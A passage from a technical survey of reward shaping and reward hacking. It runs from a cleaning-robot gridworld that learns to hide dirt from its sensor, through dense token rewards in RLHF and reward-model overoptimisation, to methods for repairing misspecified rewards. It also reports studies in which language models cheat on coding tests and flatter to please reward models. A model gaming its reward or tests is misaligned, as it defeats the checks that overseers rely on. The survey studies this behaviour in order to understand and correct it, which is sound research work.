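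Osei trained a *deep Q-network*, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table of values, for 500 episodes on one fixed layout. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 300 episodes. The resulting policy reached a sensor score of 23, covered dirt twice and delivered nothing. Deliveries stayed near zero throughout training, so the robot did not go through an earlier phase of doing the task as intended.

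A score of 23 means the robot cleared three cells, but it covered only two. Presumably it picked up the third load and kept it, which the sensor's reward does not penalize. Osei later counts two sensor points for this robot instead of three, so one of the reported figures must be wrong, but the finding that the robot made no deliveries holds either way.

### The penalties and the accounting identity

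To correct the behaviour, Osei defined a cost of 1 for each time the robot covers dirt, and a further 1 if it is still holding a load when the episode ends. The training reward became

sensor points + shaping − 2 × cost.

Covering a cell now loses a point overall. Osei also extended training to 800 episodes and supplied 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch.

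| Final policy | Shaped sensor reward only | With penalties and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Deliveries | 0 | 2 |

The sensor score is the same for both, so someone watching only the sensor would have seen no improvement.

Osei chose the cost so that it measures the gap between the proxy and the intended objective exactly. Over any episode, without discounting,

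sensor points = deliveries + cost.

The proof is by cases, according to what the robot does with each piece of dirt. Each piece that the robot clears adds one sensor point. It also adds one delivery if the robot delivers it, or one unit of cost if the robot covers it or picks it up and never delivers it. Dirt that the robot leaves alone adds nothing. The robot carries one load at a time, so these cases never overlap.

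Sensor points minus twice the cost therefore equal deliveries minus the cost, so apart from discounting, the penalised reward is the intended objective with an extra penalty for cheating. The penalties work by changing which policy is optimal, which a potential-based term cannot do.

The identity also guarantees that if the program stopped every episode before the cost could exceed some limit K, deliveries would never fall more than K below the sensor points. Osei did not train such a version. The guarantee would not ensure any deliveries, since a robot that stood still would satisfy it with no sensor points and no deliveries.

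For the corrected robot, Osei reports three sensor points, two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode holding a load, yet the paper describes its policy as free of abandonment. Discounting may partly explain why it kept the load. The penalty for an undelivered load arrives only at the last step, and fourteen steps earlier its discounted value is 2 × 0.95¹⁴ = 0.98, slightly less than the point for picking the load up. Delivering is still better, but a robot that hasn't learned to deliver can gain reward by picking up a load early and keeping it.

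The penalties also require information that the sensor did not provide. The program has to detect when the robot uses the rug, and the designer has to know that using it is cheating. Both are easy in a world with one rug and four pieces of dirt, but Osei warns that the identity may not hold elsewhere.

### What the design can and cannot show

In the experiment, an exploit of the base reward survived potential-based shaping, even with a potential that leads a loaded robot to the bin. Theory predicts this result, so a single run is reasonable evidence that the prediction holds for a neural network with limited training.

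The experiment does not show that shaping made the robot learn the exploit sooner, because Osei reports no agent trained without shaping. Osei justifies shaping by saying that exploration found neither route to reward, but later describes covering as trivially easy to reach by random exploration. A rough count supports the later description. A robot acting at random spends about 4/25 of its 40 steps on cells that started dirty and chooses the rug a sixth of the time, so it covers about one cell per episode. A robot trained without shaping might well have learned to cover.

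The improvement after the correction has several possible causes, since the second agent had penalties, demonstrations and 300 more episodes. The demonstrations seem to have mattered a lot. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the program's memory, and deliveries fell back towards the uncorrected agent's level even though the penalties were still in place. Osei trained and tested both agents on a single layout and makes no claim about others.

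### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of shaping on speed would take four groups of agents:

| | Trained on sensor points | Trained on deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Without shaping | How soon does the robot settle on covering? | Can it learn to deliver in the time allowed? |
| With shaping | Does it settle on covering sooner? | Does the potential help with the honest task? |

All four groups would need the same network, number of episodes and exploration schedule. The researcher would record covers and deliveries at regular intervals to show how fast each group settles on a policy. If the shaped agents in the left column settled on covering earlier than the unshaped ones, that would be direct evidence that shaping accelerated the exploit. If they settled on it later, the potential would have delayed the exploit.

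The right-hand column is needed because a robot can fail to deliver either because it learned that covering the sensor yields more reward or because it never learned to deliver. If agents trained on deliveries also made none in 500 episodes, Osei's first result would be weaker evidence about the sensor than it seems.

Each group would need many random seeds and several layouts. Earlier gridworld runs with a strongly shifted potential either got stuck or learned very quickly under identical settings, so a single pair of runs could suggest that shaping speeds up learning or that it slows it down. It would also help to test more than one potential, including one that rewards picking up dirt, because the effect on learning speed depends on the potential.

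Laidlaw and colleagues ran an experiment close to the top row, with no shaped agents. In their gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Over five seeds, the median true reward was 2.35 for agents trained on the proxy and 8.54 for agents trained on the true reward. The base policy scored 5.86. Agents could therefore learn the intended task, and training on the proxy led them away from it.

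*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes the closest experiment on denser rewards. Coding models that earned partial credit for each test passed began to hack slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant. The partial credit was also not potential-based.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show how easily the two reasons for failure can be confused. They trained language models to act in small gridworlds, including a boat race with rewards for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off one arrow, which earned about 22 points and almost nothing on the hidden measure of progress. Completing laps would have earned roughly 50 points of the same training reward, but the models never tried it. They had not found the best policy for their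 base reward, so a good potential might have helped them. It could not have helped in the cleaning world, where covering is the better way to earn sensor points.

### How capability and training time affect exploitation

Researchers had previously studied the speed and extent of exploitation by varying the agent instead of the shaping. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and varied the size of the neural network by factors of 100 to 10,000.

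Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly as the kind of behaviour changed. In the traffic task with average speed as the proxy, smaller networks let cars merge by slowing the others slightly, and only larger ones blocked the on-ramp. Extrapolating a trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

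Pan and colleagues tested the effect of training time only in Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying. The true reward rose, then fell as training continued. But greater capability was not always harmful. When the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks also got better game scores.

Whether a behaviour counts as exploitation in such studies depends on which reward the researchers call true. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same task with health as the true reward and a proxy that favoured saving money.

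The finding about training time has held up in language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests with known loopholes. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 0.86, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. When they switched a partly trained copy to the complete tests, the share of solutions that cheated fell from 40% to 3%. After they switched it back, the share returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

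The evidence on capability is more mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation of a weak grader rose by about 25 percentage points during training at each of three model sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of the 2022 trend, with stronger models having smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. However, that gap also includes failures that don't involve reward hacking, since a weaker model may just write worse programs.

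Cheating has both risen and fallen from one released model to another. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for cheating in coding tasks that the models had passed. The rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The conditions were not identical, but the differences are large enough to suggest that capability alone does not determine how much a model cheats.

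A model's training method and what it learned before reinforcement learning also affect how often it cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of runs, and the other in 0.6%. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train eight models on arithmetic puzzles with tests that the models could rewrite, and only two learned to cheat. They then took the models that had not learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same tests. One of these models then cheated in over 96% of its answers, while another still hardly cheated at all.

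## Dense rewards computed from a language model's reward model

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which another neural network, the reward model, computes the base reward. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is therefore a proxy reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a language model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

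Since 2024, several groups have turned this single score into many smaller rewards and cited policy invariance as a reason to think the change is safe.

### One score for a whole response

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the reward model's score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, so the return equals the score, however long the response is.

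This reward is sparse because a response of 200 tokens involves 200 decisions but receives only one score. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse" and scores 0.8. The first word matters most, but the whole 0.8 goes to the token that ends the response. The learning algorithm has to estimate the value of "Yes" by comparing many responses.

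In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write longer and longer positive film reviews. As the reviews got longer, ordinary training became less stable and often lost a good policy it had already found. Training with a reward on every token stayed stable at all lengths.

### Sharing out the score by attention

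Chan and colleagues call their method Attention Based Credit. A reward model computes its score from a weighted combination of the tokens, and the weights, known as *attention*, add up to 1 over the response. The method treats them as shares of the credit. If the score is r and token t has weight α_t, the token earns

βα_t r, plus (1 − β)r if it is the last token.

The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the score the method spreads out. If β is 1 and "Yes" receives half of the attention, the method assigns 0.4 of the 0.8 score to that word.

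Chan and colleagues try to show that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged by defining the potential of an unfinished response as the final score, r, times the total attention on the tokens so far. This potential does not fit the theorem they cite. A potential should be a function of the state, but this one depends on how the response will end, so the same opening can have many potentials. It is also not zero at the end, where the attention weights add up to 1 and the potential equals r. In the version they use for the proof, the shares are added to the ordinary score, so a response earns 2r in total.

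A simpler argument shows that the version Chan and colleagues trained with keeps the same optimal policies. Its rewards add up to βr + (1 − β)r = r, so every finished response earns the same total as before, and every policy has the same expected return. Chan and colleagues write in an appendix that their proposition would fail when β = 1. This argument still holds there, which is useful because that setting gave the highest reward on the film reviews.

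The same argument applies to later methods that divide the score in other ways. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each token contributed to the score, converts the estimates into shares that add up to 1, and multiplies each share by the score. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total among contributors. These values add up to the reward model's score by construction.

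However, equal totals do not guarantee that a learning algorithm will treat the two rewards alike. Algorithms of the kind Chan and colleagues used credit a token with the rewards from that token onwards. This is normally harmless, since a decision cannot affect rewards that came before it. With attention shares it can, because the ending of a response changes how much attention the opening gets. Suppose a model has written an opening and can finish it in two ways:

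| | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the finished response | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Attention on the opening | 60% | 20% |
| Reward for the opening | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Reward for the ending | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The reward model scores ending A higher, but the tokens of ending B receive more reward, so an algorithm that counts only future rewards would favour B. This would move the language model away from the reward model's optimum, but not necessarily toward what people want.

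### Crediting each token with the change in score

RED, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids this difficulty. It asks the reward model to score the unfinished response after every token, and gives each token the change in score that it caused. Let R(x, y₁…y_t) be the score of prompt x followed by the first t tokens. Token t earns

R(x, y₁…y_t) − R(x, y₁…y_{t−1}).

The sum telescopes, so a response of T tokens earns

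R(x, y₁…y_T) − R(x),

which is the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Suppose the prompt about Mickey Mouse scores 0.1 alone, and that two responses go as follows:

| | Begins with "Yes" | Begins with "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the first word | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Final score | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Reward for the first word | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward for the rest | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.7 | −0.4 |

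The final scores differ by 1.1, and so do the totals. The language model does not control its prompts, so the 0.1 subtracted from each response's score does not change which response is best.

RED also satisfies the conditions of the invariance theorem. The potential is the score of the unfinished response, and it drops to zero once the response is complete. The last token's reward is then the final score minus the potential of the state before it, which matches the reward RED assigns. The prompt's score is the potential of the start state, which potential-based shaping always subtracts from the total reward as a constant. Once the model has written an opening, the rewards for those tokens are fixed, so the remaining rewards rank the possible endings in the same order as their final scores.

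The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones may be poor. Poor intermediate scores cannot change the optimal policy, because they cancel when the token rewards are added up, but they could slow learning. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the token rewards and adjusting the last one to keep the total the same. Training still did better than with a single score at the end.

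Human comparisons cannot determine the constant that RED subtracts. As Liu and colleagues explain, the usual model of such comparisons depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt would fit the data equally well. RED keeps the ranking of responses, which the comparisons do determine.

### The same result under a KL penalty

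In practice developers rarely maximise the score alone. They also penalise the language model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence*: the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely it is than the reference model to write them. The training objective becomes

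average score − τ × KL divergence,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this has a known form. It writes response y with probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/τ) ÷ Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting R(x) from every score multiplies every term for that prompt by the same factor, exp(−R(x)/τ). Z(x) shrinks by that factor too, so the probabilities do not change. RED therefore keeps the optimal policy under a KL penalty as well. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves the corresponding result for individual tokens with γ at 1.

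For example, suppose the reference model gives an accurate answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the accurate answer 1 and the flattering one 3, and τ is 1.

| Reward for the whole response | Accurate | Flattering | How often the optimal policy flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1 | 3 | 45% |
| RED, if the prompt alone scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 45% |
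| Attention shares, total kept constant | 1 | 3 | 45% |
| Attention shares added to the score | 2 | 6 | 86% |

The last row is the version in Chan and colleagues' proof. Doubling every score is harmless without a KL penalty, but with one it has the same effect as halving τ. Their experiments avoided this effect by keeping the total constant.

The penalty helps, because without it the optimal policy would always flatter. But the 45% flattery rate is still more than four times the reference model's, and neither method of spreading the reward lowers it.

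### From the reward model's optimum to human preferences

Chan and colleagues write that their equivalence result leaves "no danger of objective mismatch". The objective here is the reward model's score, and any policy that is optimal for the token rewards is also optimal for that score. The result does not cover a mismatch between the score and what people want. Later in the paper, they call the reward model only a proxy for human preference and bring in an outside judge for that reason.

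The appendix on RED makes a stronger claim. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. R is a reward function trained on human preferences.
2. Potential-based shaping leaves every action's advantage under R unchanged.
3. The training algorithm uses only advantages, so the optimal policy under R stays the same.
4. Therefore shaping "preserves alignment with human preferences throughout training".

The first three steps support a conclusion about R. The fourth also requires that policies which do well under R do well by human preferences, which the proof does not show. The claim that the result holds "throughout training" does not follow either, because only exact advantages stay the same, and RED helps by changing the advantage estimates.

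Koo and colleagues state the same guarantee more carefully. They conclude that policy invariance keeps their method "faithful to the original reward model", which is the strongest claim the mathematics supports.

### What happens when training pushes a reward model too far

Reward models usually fail through over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without collecting new human judgements at every step. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of humans to label the data for training a second, proxy reward model. They then optimised against the proxy and recorded the gold score, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

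They also found a formula for the curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold score gained is

d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

The problem persists without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the human comparisons, and Li and colleagues point out that RED has the same optimal policy as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods of this family also over-optimise, and that the same formula fits their results when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists some of the behaviours that generally contribute to the decline in language models, including padding, agreeing with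 the user and making up reasoning.

How far it is safe to optimise depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. This fitted the measurements closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. The sensible K therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and a developer who allows much more than that risks over-optimising.

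In their theoretical model, the gold scores of responses are independent draws from a bell curve. They prove that an upper bound of the same form holds in this model for any policy based on the M comparisons, however it is trained. If the model is a fair approximation, the bound should apply to token rewards too. Attention Based Credit and RED derive denser rewards from an existing reward model, but they collect no new human judgements, so M does not change.

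### Speed per step and reward per unit of divergence

"Faster learning" can mean two things here, and they carry different risks.

A method may reach the same policies in fewer training steps. For example, suppose that Gao and colleagues' formula holds with a = 1 and b = 0.5, and that ordinary training brings a model to the peak of the curve in 1,000 steps. Suppose also that token rewards make the KL divergence grow two or four times as fast without changing the curve.

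| After 1,000 steps | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Twice as fast | 14.8 | 1.26 |
| Four times as fast | 29.6 | 0.83 |

A pure gain in speed is safe if the developer stops training at a fixed KL divergence. Stopping at 7.4, for example, would give the full 1.36 in less time. The gain may be harmful if the developer stops at a fixed step, because keeping the old number of steps would produce a higher proxy score and a worse model.

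A method may instead earn more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. Stopping at a fixed divergence does not show whether the extra reward is an improvement, because two models equally far from the reference model can get their scores in different ways.

For small divergences it is possible to work out what the best policy for the proxy would gain. That policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(t × proxy score), for some small t. This raises the average of any quantity by t times its covariance with the proxy score, at a cost of t²σ_P²/2 in KL divergence, where σ_P is the standard deviation of the proxy score over the reference model's responses. At a divergence of K the gains are therefore about

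- σ_P√(2K) in proxy score
- ρσ_G√(2K) in gold score

where σ_G is the standard deviation of the gold score and ρ is its correlation with the proxy. Real training runs fall short of the first figure, and better credit for tokens can bring them closer to it. How much gold score comes with it depends on ρ, which is a fact about the reward model. If ρ is 0.8, most of the improvement is real, and if ρ is negative, better optimisation does harm from the start.

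*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses actual human ratings to study how much people would gain from a small amount of optimisation against a given proxy. It starts from the observation that the improvement in the proxy score does not determine that gain.

Chan and colleagues report that, over ten runs on film reviews, Attention Based Credit reached the best average reward of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. It also had the higher reward at almost every level of KL divergence. But the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a review sounded, so the result is about proxy reward at a given divergence and does not show whether the reviews were any better.

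### What outside judges found

Chan and colleagues evaluated their question-answering model with an outside automatic judge whose rankings correlate at 0.93 with human rankings. The judge preferred answers from Attention Based Credit to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. This is good evidence that the extra reward reflected a real improvement, at least at the point where they stopped training.

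They also warn that a method designed to optimise the reward model better could worsen over-fitting to it. They did not observe this, but say they had not explored it fully.

In their question-answering task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with one score at the end of the response, 6.55 with the score divided among tokens by attention, and 6.44 with it spread evenly over all tokens. An even spread contains no information about which tokens mattered, so most of the improvement probably came from having rewards throughout the response.

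RED's results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the reward model's score and the trained model's *lead* in GPT-4's comparisons (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses), for ordinary training and for RED with the same algorithm.

| Task and starting model | Reward score, ordinary | Reward score, RED | Lead, ordinary | Lead, RED |
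|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The reward score rose in all six cases. GPT-4's lead grew a lot in three and barely changed in the other three. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, so changes of one or two points mean little.

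The rise in reward poorly predicts the change in the lead. For summaries with LLaMA, the reward score rose by only 0.004 and the lead by 18 points. For questions with LLaMA3, the reward score rose by 1.66 and the lead by half a point, because wins rose from 38% to 44.5% but losses rose too, from 25.5% to 31.5%. RED made the responses more different from the original model's, and about as many got worse as got better. This could be an early sign of over-optimisation, or GPT-4 and the reward model may simply rate responses by different criteria. The tables do not include KL divergences, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

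Li and colleagues also tried Attention Based Credit. In question answering with LLaMA, it reached a reward score of −0.428, compared with 1.455 for ordinary training, even though both methods give the same total reward for every response. They suggest that attention is an inaccurate measure of which parts of a response determined the reward model's score. Another possible factor is that the credit for the start of a response changes depending on how the response ends. Whatever the cause, the method learned badly despite a guarantee about the optimal policy.

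A third set of experiments used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and trained the language model on half the difference between their scores. With one algorithm, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270, but the harm score rose from 0.852 to 2.049 and the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. The combined reward fell from 0.24 to 0.11, so the model got worse at the task it was trained on rather than gaming its reward. With a different algorithm and the same starting model, the combined reward rose from 0.50 to 0.65 and the share of safe responses rose from 50% to 55%.

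Koo and colleagues' results are also mixed. They trained models on two collections of human or AI preferences and used GPT-4 to judge the responses against those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | First collection: score | First collection: wins | Second collection: score | Second collection: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention shares | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
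| Shares from Shapley values | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |

In the first collection, ordinary training raised the reward score from 5.40 to 5.94 but won fewer than half of the comparisons. Koo and colleagues suspect over-fitting to the reward model. Shapley shares won more often with nearly the same reward score, and they conclude that rewards of this kind avoid such over-fitting. That conclusion seems too strong, because in the second collection Shapley shares had a higher reward score than ordinary training but won less often.

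The experiments show that token rewards often help, and an outside judge sometimes confirms the improvement. They don't show whether token rewards make over-optimisation better or worse. Gao and colleagues' set-up would be a good way to find out. A researcher could train one group of models on the proxy's final score and another on token rewards from the same proxy, then plot the gold score against both training steps and KL divergence. If the two groups followed the same curve against KL divergence, the token rewards would only have made training faster.

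### Potentials for reasoning steps and agents' turns

More recent work applies potentials to larger units than tokens, such as the steps of a mathematical argument or the turns of an agent using tools. The potential often comes from a second model, while the base reward is a separate check on the final result. The potential-based form can then protect against inflated scores from the second model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that models which score individual steps give noisier signals, and that training on them may lead to severe reward hacking. Yang and colleagues add that every extra shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. But if the step scores enter only as a potential that ends at zero, inflating them cannot raise the total reward.

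*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the theorem's conditions correctly for an agent's turns and lets the potential depend on the whole conversation history up to each turn. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on how much text a model still has to write. Both that paper and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) make the guarantee depend on a fixed potential, which Devlin and Kudenko's extension does not require.

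Some papers still overlook the condition that the potential must be zero at the end state. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives a bonus for the quality of a model's reasoning and presents a policy invariance theorem. But its shaping rewards over a response sum to the bonus for the finished response, so the potential is not zero at the end. DIVER's diversity bonus had the same flaw. The flaw is harmless in Attention Based Credit because the leftover term is the base reward itself. A bonus for reasoning quality is different from a reward for correct answers, so adding it can change which policy is best.

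*Tev* (2026) deliberately keeps the final potential and states that this changes the objective. It trains agents on long tasks, using a potential that measures progress from 0 to 1. Each run receives 1 point if it passes, plus λ times its final progress. A passing run always receives 1 + λ, which is more than any failing run can receive, but an agent that passes less often can still have a higher average reward. With λ at 0.5, an agent that passes half the time and makes no progress on its failed runs averages 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. One that passes 40% of the time and gets 90% of the way on its failed runs averages 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.87. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the designer values partial work, and *Tev* gives a bound on when such reversals can happen.

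## Corrections that work by changing the optimal policy

*Tev* changes the objective on purpose, and a designer with a misspecified base reward has to do the same. If every optimal policy for the base reward is bad, any correction that makes only good policies optimal changes the set of optimal policies and reverses the ranking of some pairs of policies, so it cannot be potential-based.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines the *proxy gap* as the true reward minus the proxy reward, so adding the gap to the proxy would recover the true reward. If the gap were a potential-based term, the two rewards would already rank all policies identically, and the proxy would need no correction.

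### A penalty in the corridor

In the corridor, the proxy gap is −10 for hiding the dirt and zero for every other move. A designer can change the optimal policy without closing the whole gap. A penalty of 3 for hiding cuts its reward from 10 to 7, which lowers the return for walking straight to the hiding place from 8.10 to 0.81 × 7 = 5.67. Removing the dirt still returns 6.48, so it is now the best policy from the start state.

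A potential can copy the penalty but not its effect. Let Φ be 3 at position 2 and zero everywhere else. Hiding the dirt now costs 3 points, as before, but the step that leads to position 2 gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points:

| Walk to the hiding place | First move | Second move | Third move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 for hiding | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.67 |
| Potential of 3 at position 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 7 | 8.10 |

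The gain and the loss cancel after discounting, and other potentials fare no better.

Any penalty above 2 is enough for a robot that begins at the start. With a penalty of 3, however, a robot at position 1 still does better by hiding the dirt (6.30) than by walking back to remove the other dirt (5.83). The penalty must exceed 4.75 to correct the policy at every position. The designer therefore needs to know that hiding is bad and roughly how bad it is. Osei had this information for the cleaning robot, but in larger tasks the designer may not know which behaviour to penalise.

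### Learning a correction from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method that keeps the designer's proxy R and learns a correction g(s,a,s′) to add to it. The sum R + g looks like a shaped reward, but g can be any function of a move, so it can change the optimal policy. The method also needs a *reference policy* for comparison, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

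1. Train a policy on R + g, with g at zero in the first round.
2. Record episodes from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Pair each trained episode with each reference episode, and ask a person which of the two is better.
4. Refit g to all the judgements so far.

The fit uses a standard model of human judgements, in which the probability that a person prefers episode A to episode B is

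1 ÷ (1 + exp(return of B − return of A)).

Suppose that the reference policy in the corridor removes the dirt, the trained policy hides it, and the person prefers removal. Under the proxy, the model gives this preference a probability of 17%, because hiding has a return 1.62 higher. If g is −3 for hiding, the probability rises to 69%. A potential-based g would leave it at 17%, so no potential can express the information in comparisons like this one.

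Raising the reward for removing the dirt would also fit the judgement. The researchers prefer to lower the reward for the rejected episode, because in most known cases of reward hacking the proxy was too generous to something. The method chooses g to minimise

misfit + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)²,

where g(A) is the discounted sum of the corrections over episode A. The first average covers the pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, and discourages g from changing them. The second covers the pairs it ranked wrongly, and discourages g from changing the preferred episode. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the judgements can eventually override these preferences.

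This can be very efficient if the proxy is nearly right. Suppose an agent chooses one of 100 doors. The proxy rates door 1 highest and door 100, the best one, second. The reference policy always picks door 2, which is better than door 1. After one comparison, the method lowers door 1 below door 2, and the agent moves on to door 100. With random pairs, it would take 50 comparisons on average to get one involving door 1. But if the proxy's second choice were better than door 2 without being the best door, the method would still stop there, because every later comparison would agree with the proxy. Given error-free judgements of every pair and some further assumptions, a policy that no longer changes between rounds is provably at least as good as the reference policy, but it may not be optimal.

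They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and on a harder version of the tomato gridworld. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward because expert judgements would have cost too much. Across nine random seeds, no rival did significantly better than the method in any task once the comparisons had begun. In every task except traffic, the method significantly outperformed each rival in at least one round.

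The competing methods' failures in the tomato world show how a correction can go wrong. One method learned a reward from scratch. In its comparisons, episodes with more visits to tomato squares were always preferred, so after 1,800 comparisons it rewarded the robot for being on a tomato square. The robot therefore stayed on one square, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each. Another method learned a correction without deliberately comparing the trained policy with the reference policy. Its robot kept heading for the sprinkler, so the method raised the reward for the few tomatoes along that route and never learned about the rest.

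Repair worked about as well with a random reference policy, but in the tomato world it failed to find a near-optimal policy when the proxy was random. It also did worse there when the judgements were so noisy that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the repaired reward was still a proxy with exploitable weaknesses.

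### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

A designer may have no judgements to learn from, but still believe that the proxy tracks the true reward reasonably well during ordinary behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* formalises this belief by assuming that the two rewards have a known correlation r across the states and actions that a reference policy visits, as in the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Many possible true rewards meet this condition, and the method trains a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives that policy the lowest return.

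Rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the result P. Every candidate for the true reward, rescaled in the same way, then has the form

rP + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and does not correlate with P. Nothing else limits Z, so in the worst case it is low wherever the trained policy goes more often than the reference policy. The worst-case return then comes to

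r E[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[P]²).

E[P] is the average of P under the trained policy. The divergence χ² measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, under the reference policy, of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is the trained policy's visit frequency for a state and action divided by the reference policy's. The formula adds proxy reward in proportion to r and subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour that the gain in proxy reward does not account for.

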